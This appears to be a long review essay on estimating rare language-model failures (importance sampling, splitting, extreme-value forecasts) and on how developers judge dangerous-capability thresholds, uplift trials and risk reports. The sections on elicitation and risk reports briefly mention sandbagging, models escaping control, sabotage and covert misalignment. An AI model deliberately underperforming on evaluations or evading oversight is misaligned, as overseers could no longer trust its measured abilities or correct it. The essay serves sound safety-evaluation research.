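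Asking a question only three times will miss many rare failures. A model that fails on a question 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three tries in a row, but only a 13% chance of passing 100 in a row. Some of the differences Broadwater found may come from the higher temperatures rather than the repetition. He also defines failure broadly, counting gibberish as well as harmful answers.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated requests many more times in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. They compared a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

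| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but Qwen looked safer after about 1,000 tries.

Grading errors could account for part of the increase. A program judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. The program must make this error less often on Olmo's answers, because only 17.9% of those requests had any flagged answer. But a test for rare failures needs a grader whose false alarms are even rarer than the failures, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that programs like this one make mistakes.

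The same number of runs gives a better measure of the average failure rate when each run uses a new question than when questions are repeated. But repeats show how the risk of failure varies from one question to another, and knowing this makes it possible to forecast failures.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They measure elicitation probability, the chance that a model shows a given behavior in response to a particular query. A query that has never caused a failure can still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, so forecasters can measure risk before any failure occurs.

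The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score. For example, p = 0.1% has a score of −1.93 and p = 10% has a score of −0.83.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
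4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would reach, and convert this score back into a probability.

For step 4, let Q be the score that one query in n reaches. Then S = 1/n, and the line gives:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose the line from 1,000 test queries implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. The forecast elicitation probability is 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000, 2.1% for the worst in 100,000 and 5.4% for the worst in a million. If the sign of b were reversed, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would be 98.6%.

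The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of ordinary values. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, where the chance of exceeding a level far out in the tail falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel type here, but don't prove that the scores follow it.

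### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects where a model should withhold information. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific forbidden answer. This takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers, but it leaves out every other wording. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

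The straight-line method had a smaller average error than a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates mainly from ordinary queries. Its mean error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. Its forecasts were also too low less often, 34% of the time compared with 72%. This second advantage may matter more, since a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

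The error of a factor of 50 is also an average, and most of the straight-line forecasts did much better, with 72% falling within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the mean error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

The straight-line method beat the bell curve by a wider margin when Jones and colleagues forecast how often queries would pass a set level of risk. Its mean error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. In a more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for signs of useful forbidden information. Sometimes no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but some query in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of such cases.

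Risk can also be high when no single query is dangerous. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk. Their method was off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

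The forecasts cover at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even when that assumption holds, a small test can miss rare kinds of query that often cause failures. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of these, and a line through its ten highest scores would then not account for them.

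Angell and colleagues also used a sample of queries to forecast the worst case among other queries, with good results, but their test was easier. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the sample and 70% to the set to be forecast, so nearly every request had rewordings in both.

### Importance sampling

Forecasts of this kind need accurate elicitation probabilities, and direct sampling is slow when those probabilities are small. Importance sampling reduces the work by drawing answers from an altered model that fails often, then correcting for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. For answers drawn from the altered model:

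estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered one fails once in five. Out of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are failures. If the alteration made every failing answer 2,000 times as likely, each failure counts as 1/2,000. The 100 failures then add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 answers gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000. An evaluator who drew 500 answers from the real model would see no failures 95% of the time.

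In practice, an alteration raises the probability of some failing answers much more than others, so the weights p(x)/q(x) are uneven and a few answers can dominate the estimate. The worst case is a form of failure that the altered model almost never produces. If that form accounts for half of the true rate, the estimate will usually be about half of what it should be, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. If one such answer does appear, its very large weight makes the estimate far too high.

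The methods differ mainly in how they alter the model. Angell and colleagues add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse, and use a small pilot sample to choose how strongly to apply it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) retrain the model to fail, and hold it closer to the original when the weights become too uneven. Their method doesn't need examples of the failure, which is an advantage when nobody has seen one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026) instead start with an ordinary answer, repeatedly cut it at some point and write a new ending, and accept or reject each change in a way that favors rare answers.

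Reichherzer and colleagues study models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to avoid a particular failure. They reverse this training's changes to each token's probability, and continue past the point that matches the original model until the failure is common. They then count the failures and calculate how fast the natural logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength of the reversal. If this rate of change is constant, they can extend a straight line back to the fine-tuned model to estimate its failure rate. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at a strength of 4.5, and the fine-tuned model is at −1. If the logarithm fell by 1.5 for each unit of strength, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000.

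### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. For example, if a failure requires three steps in turn, each with a probability of one in 100, the failure has a probability of one in a million. An evaluator can estimate the first step's probability from 10,000 runs, then continue from copies of the runs that reached it to estimate the second, and repeat this for the third. In the ideal case, these 30,000 partial runs give the overall probability with a relative standard error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 34 million full runs to be as precise.

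Liu and colleagues apply a version of this to text. They generate many answers at once, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy answers in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if the sorting is useless, though it is then much noisier.

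### What the methods save and where they fail

The figures below come from each method's own tests.

| Method | Rarest failures checked against direct counts | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Liu and colleagues | About 1 in 100,000 | About 2 times at best on one story prompt |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 graded answers instead of hundreds of thousands |
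| Yang and colleagues | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computation on average for failures rarer than 1 in 10 million |

We can't rank the methods by these savings, because direct sampling needs ten times as many runs whenever a failure becomes ten times rarer, so any method that still works on rarer failures will show a larger saving. Yang and colleagues report the largest saving, for events such as particular tokens appearing in short texts by two small models. They chose such events because other methods could measure the true probabilities, but finding a word is much simpler than recognizing a harmful plan. Yang and colleagues also report that Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

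Liu and colleagues found that a poor guide can make splitting less efficient than direct sampling. On the story prompt, where the true probability was 1.24 in 100,000, sorting the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity gave the twofold saving. Sorting them only by how toxic they already were made the method less than half as efficient as direct sampling. Even the best version gave noisy estimates. They averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repeats, with a standard deviation of 2.00 in 100,000, so any one estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

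The splitting method did much better when the definition of failure changed after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the level at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method then gave an estimate 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. The splitting methods guided by internal activity were off by about 2% or less. A developer whose safety policy changes every few months would have good reason to accept splitting's smaller saving.

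Reichherzer and colleagues tested their straight-line method on 41 failure rates for Qwen3-8B, a small model writing short pieces of insecure code, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. They also tried importance sampling on the same answers, and it was often more accurate when failures took a single form. It became unreliable when the amplified model rarely wrote the failures that the real model made. One of its estimates was 1.3% of the directly counted rate, and another was 11 times too high, though that direct count contained only five failures. The straight-line estimates for these two cases were 131% and 86% of the counted rates. In another case, the straight-line estimate was five times too high, while importance sampling was only a third too high. An evaluator can't tell which method is more accurate in a given case without the direct counts that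 the estimates are meant to replace.

The saving is also mainly in grading. On the short tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues needed about a quarter as many graded answers as the version of Angell and colleagues' method they compared against, but generated nearly as many answers in total. Needing fewer graded answers is valuable if people do the grading, and less so if a program does it with little compute.

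Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and left out any request whose samples contained no failures. Their check therefore supports estimates near one in 10,000 but not the smallest ones, which are as low as 5 in a trillion.

### The cost of guessing too low

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a wrong estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) consider a simpler problem, the chance that a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely output. They tested several methods on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using very small models on which other researchers had run 4.3 billion random inputs.

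One common scoring rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, charges an estimate p of a true probability q a penalty of:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which is awkward because methods that search for triggering inputs often find none. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of rules that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize low estimates than high ones.

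That choice changed the ranking of the methods. The paper's own splitting method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method did best because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. If the more accurate estimate is above zero, a cautious developer could instead multiply it by a safety factor, which keeps the measurement separate from the decision about how careful to be.

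### When users change

These calculations apply only to queries like those in the test, and real users may ask different ones. Suppose a model completes a million trials without a failure, so its failure rate is at most 3 in a million. Then people discover a new use that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the model fails on it 1% of the time. This use alone adds 10 failures per million queries, more than three times the bound, even though the model has not changed.

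Small changes of wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A test that uses a single wording could therefore miss most of the risk from people who ask for the same thing in their own way. Attackers also adapt, dropping the wordings that fail and sharing the ones that work. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts against such changes. (Repeated attempts add to the risk too, often following a power law.)

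The methods also haven't been adapted to agents. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason at length first. In importance sampling, an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the uneven weights make a sample about as informative as an equally weighted sample 37% of its size. Over 1,000 tokens, the figure falls below 0.01%, and an agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in a day's work.

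### When failures aren't independent

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same prompt usually aren't independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 90 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. Treating these as 9,000 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.03%. But if the model always gives the same result on a given prompt, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3.3%. Broadwater treats his repeated runs as independent for simplicity and warns that his uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if the runs are not independent.

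Failures in use can also arrive together. If a million users each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, there will be one failure on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 10 million. Now suppose that a faulty update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 1,000 failures at once, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The average is still one failure, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that the first case practically rules out. A user who cares about the size of the worst day needs to know which case applies, and the average failure rate is the same in both. (How to weigh failures by their severity is a separate question.)

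Dependence also weakens the most common remedy, a second system that checks the first. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses and a checker independently misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes, the pair fails once in a million uses. If the checker misses 1% of them because both systems have the same blind spots, the pair fails once in 100,000 uses. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can show such programs fail independently at the rates that matter, because it would have to observe both programs failing at once. Developers who use one language model to check another have the same problem, and the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

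A gradual release avoids some of these difficulties because the trials come from real users, but ruling out rare failures still takes many trials. If a developer gives a new model 1% of its traffic for a day and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound is 300 failures a day once the model handles all the traffic. After 100 such days, the bound falls to three a day, but only if the users stay the same and someone notices every failure.

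## What tests can show about dangerous-capability thresholds

Some of the most serious dangers of AI come from people who would use a model to do harm. Developers prepare for this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. They must judge whether a new model has reached a threshold, and much of their evidence is test scores.

### What the thresholds describe

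The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to produce and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches another threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

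OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help that lets them do more than they could with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process with suitable equipment and no human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical level.

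According to the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

The weapons thresholds compare what people could do with the model to what they could do without it, while a benchmark score describes only the model. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly but a novice with a search engine does equally well, the model adds little. None of the thresholds is a test score, and their definitions don't put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's framework, notes that the framework doesn't discuss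 the details of the tests.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that these company documents now have some legal weight. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate one, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

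### The best performance, not the typical one

An attacker will use whatever method works best, so whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its best performance, not its average. Elicitation means trying to bring out that performance through prompting, tools, further training or more computing power.

Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult step of a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. An attacker who can easily check the results and tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. If better tools raise the rate to 10%, 22 attempts are enough for a 90% chance. Reporting the original average of 2% would make the model look nearly harmless. Repetition helps much less in a laboratory, where one attempt can take weeks, so the single-attempt rate is a better guide there.

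Evaluators can easily do too little to elicit a model's abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its own testing in 2024, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low. A model may also refuse dangerous requests, so a low score could reflect its safety training more than its ability. Or it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds to sandbagging by finding a way to elicit the model's abilities despite it, or else by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

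Ordinary users also get less from a model than it can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Testing novices therefore shows what unskilled people get from a model today, but they might get more later if someone skilled published good prompts or built a tool for them.

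### A chain is limited by its hardest step

Causing large-scale harm usually takes several steps, and failure at any of them stops the attempt. Suppose a project has five steps. The table gives the chance that a novice with a model's help completes each step, given that they completed the earlier ones.

| Model | Steps 1 to 4, each | Step 5 | Mean of the five | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
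| Original | 70% | 1% | 56% | 0.24% |
| Better at steps 1 to 4 | 95% | 1% | 76% | 0.81% |
| Better at step 5 | 70% | 80% | 72% | 19% |
| Better at all five | 95% | 80% | 92% | 65% |

Improving the first four steps raises the mean by 20 points but the chance of finishing the project by only about half a point. Improving only the fifth step raises the mean by 16 points and the chance of finishing by 19. The chance of finishing can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest step, so progress on the first four steps alone could never raise it above 1%.

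An increase of half a percentage point could still matter if many people try. Among 1,000 novices, the expected number who finish rises from 2.4 to 8.1, more than three times as many. Whether that counts as significant help depends on whether the developer looks at the ratio or the difference, and the definitions don't specify which.

A bottleneck also provides only temporary protection. Once a model is good at the first four steps, progress on the fifth raises the chance of finishing from 0.81% to 65%. An attacker might also get past the fifth step without a better model, by hiring a specialist, buying a product that makes the step unnecessary, or trying repeatedly if each attempt takes little time or money.

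Evaluators should report results for each step separately and pay most attention to the lowest. A mean over all test questions can hide a low result because it weights each step by its share of the questions. A written test might have hundreds of questions about planning an experiment and none that measure skill with laboratory equipment, even if most novices fail because they lack that skill.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

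Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability (ruling it out) is often easier than showing that the model has it (ruling it in). Suppose that any model able to help a novice make a weapon could also answer a certain set of laboratory questions. If a model does badly on those questions even after evaluators try hard to elicit its best performance, it probably can't provide the help. If it does well, it might still be unable to help, because the questions are only a proxy for that help, which is hard to measure directly.

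Bayes' rule shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose that before testing, experts think a model has a 20% chance of being past the threshold. The table compares three tests.

| Test | Models past the threshold that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of being past it after failing | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with strong elicitation | 98% | 60% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Same proxy with weak elicitation | 70% | 45% | 12% | 28% |
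| Saturated test | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |

With strong elicitation, failing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 1.2%, while passing raises it only to 29%. Failing is far less reassuring when elicitation is weak, because three in ten dangerous models then fail too.

A test is saturated when models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. If harmless and dangerous models both pass 99% of the time, a 20% estimate that a model is dangerous stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails. A near-perfect score on such a test is therefore not evidence of danger, but the failures of earlier models are not a reason to keep treating the current one as safe.

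As models improve, they stop getting the low scores that used to reassure developers. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than the company would like. A developer can then be unable to rule a capability in or out. OpenAI was in this position for several weeks with its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

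Showing that a model has a dangerous capability requires a test close to the real effect, and some fields allow closer tests than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Evaluators can test much of this on isolated copies of real software, where a working attack is direct evidence of the capability. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so biologists have to test models on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

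### Trials of novices with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI models and compare their success. The comparison measures how much the models add to what people could do without them, which a benchmark doesn't.

On Zhang's computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Results were available for experts with the internet but not AI on four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

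*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

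The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 who used the internet without AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded.

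The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each of 21 steps. The exception was the final step of a task on which the models often gave wrong information. A bottleneck would produce this pattern of progress on most steps but no visible gain at the end, though so few people finished that chance could also explain it.

The trial was too small to show that AI gave no help. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. To have a good chance of detecting it, the trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had. When Hong and colleagues combined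 the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The two studies differ in their tasks, participants and measures, so the gap between 4.2 and 1.4 isn't a precise estimate of what benchmarks miss. The gap is still a reason not to treat success on computer tasks as proof of success in the laboratory. Models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks before the laboratory trial, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

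The trial's conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. The participants had a well-equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain in secret. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, or accomplices with relevant experience.

Its results are also old by AI standards. The paper appeared in February 2026 but tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger models have come out since. A finding that a model gives little help therefore goes out of date quickly, while a finding of substantial help would last longer, since later models would probably be at least as useful to novices unless safeguards stopped them.

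### Setting a cut-off

Tests and trials leave some uncertainty, so a developer must decide how much evidence of danger is enough to act on. As with biopsies and sepsis alerts, the answer depends on how harmful a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. If missing a real danger is r times as harmful as a false alarm, acting has the lower expected harm when the chance of danger is above 1/(r + 1).

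If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should use the safeguards when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the developer should use them when the chance is above 1%. In the earlier example, a model that failed a test with strong elicitation still had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. That is low enough to go without the safeguards in the first case but not in the second. A model that failed with weak elicitation had a 12% chance, which is too high in both cases.

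The same rule gives a cut-off for test scores. Suppose one model in five is past the threshold. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 70 for those models and 50 for the others, and a standard deviation of 10 in each group.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67 | 38% | 5% |
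| 9 times | 56 | 8% | 28% |
| 99 times | 44 | 0.5% | 73% |

When missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is below the average score of a harmless model. A developer who acted only on scores of 70 or more, where 70 is the typical score of a dangerous model, would miss half of the dangerous models.

Flagging 73% of harmless models would be intolerable if every flag stopped a release. It makes more sense if a flag leads to a closer and more expensive assessment, such as an uplift trial. Google DeepMind added a similar step in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, its new tracked capability levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when risks become significant, before a model reaches a critical level.

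The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Extra filters may inconvenience some legitimate researchers, while halting development, as OpenAI promises at its Critical level, could make a company lose its position in the market. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It therefore recommends some safeguards for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone, a change that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The argument may be right, but it suits a company that would rather not pause, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence.

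A cut-off should also leave a margin for improvement between tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on rough predictions instead.

### Are capability thresholds a measure of risk?

Critics object that a capability is only one part of risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) follow a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They find that new safety practices for advanced AI often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. Suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The same capability adds 0.02 expected successes if ten people try and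 20 if 10,000 try.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and they measure whether a company made a commitment, not how well it carried it out. The frameworks have changed since then, but Anthropic's current policy still uses a vague phrase, "significantly help".

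The main defence of thresholds is that developers can use them. Nobody has the data to directly estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, but a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger closely is that it must be able to measure capabilities that closely follow the potential for severe harm. A threshold also gives a company a reason to build safeguards before it needs them.

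Both sides favour thresholds, where a measured sign of danger at a set level requires safeguards of matching strength. Stelling and colleagues mainly want companies to derive these levels from a stated amount of acceptable risk, with a margin for error. This would make a threshold easier to criticize, since outsiders could dispute the amount of risk or the reasoning that links it to the test. That reasoning would still be uncertain, because someone would have to guess how many people would try to misuse the model.

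Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. It now publishes reports every three to six months that assess overall risk as well as whether models have crossed its thresholds. At the thresholds, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead of meeting a fixed list of requirements. This allows for evidence that no single test can provide, but it also makes decisions harder to predict, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment. It revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July, both times to match more closely the danger it had in mind. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily distinguish such improvements from weakened standards unless companies explain them. Anthropic published a marked-up copy and a short explanation with each revision.

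Outsiders also need to know how the tests were done. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether its conclusions apply more widely. They propose giving independent auditors access to unpublished details. If a company claims to have ruled out a capability, such an auditor could check how hard its evaluators tried to elicit it.

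## How the threshold decisions of 2025 and 2026 were made

By 2025, the leading developers often could not show whether a new model had crossed a capability threshold. They still had to decide which safeguards to use, and they based those decisions on evidence that ranged from controlled trials to staff surveys and forecasts.

### Acting early in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use for chemical and biological weapons. The company added them because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it hadn't concluded that the model had. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on average as those with only the internet. These averages were useful because the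 threshold is also defined by comparing people with and without the model.

The safeguards included filters for a narrow range of weapons questions and better protection against theft of the model. Most users would never notice either, so a false alarm would have done fairly little harm.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's framework doesn't set a benchmark score that could have determined the classification.

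Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical capability level for help with cyberattacks but had passed an alert threshold below it. The company thought a model might reach the critical level within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Its evidence came from hacking exercises, with results for each level of difficulty. Results on the hard exercises are more useful here than the overall average, because a model can also raise the average by solving more of the easy ones.

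An aggregate metric, the time horizon, had a larger role in METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025. METR judged that OpenAI's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research or escaping control in the next six months, and based this partly on extending the trend in time horizons. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the assessment among its recent work.

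### From pass or fail to overall risk

Anthropic's older policy attached safeguards to each threshold, so a finding that a model had crossed one largely determined what the company had to do. In a risk report, the company makes a case for how likely a catastrophe is, given a model's abilities, its behavior and the safeguards around it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on the models in use in the summer of 2025. They concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that substantially contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not entirely negligible. Anthropic's 2026 policy made such reports a regular requirement.

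Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026, for example, makes eight main claims in its section on misalignment, which means a model having aims its developers didn't intend. Two of them are that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model in every setting is very unlikely, and that if it exists, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of a catastrophe from this source would be at most 0.8%. With 10% and 50%, it could be as high as 5%. Test scores enter this argument only indirectly, for example as evidence that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

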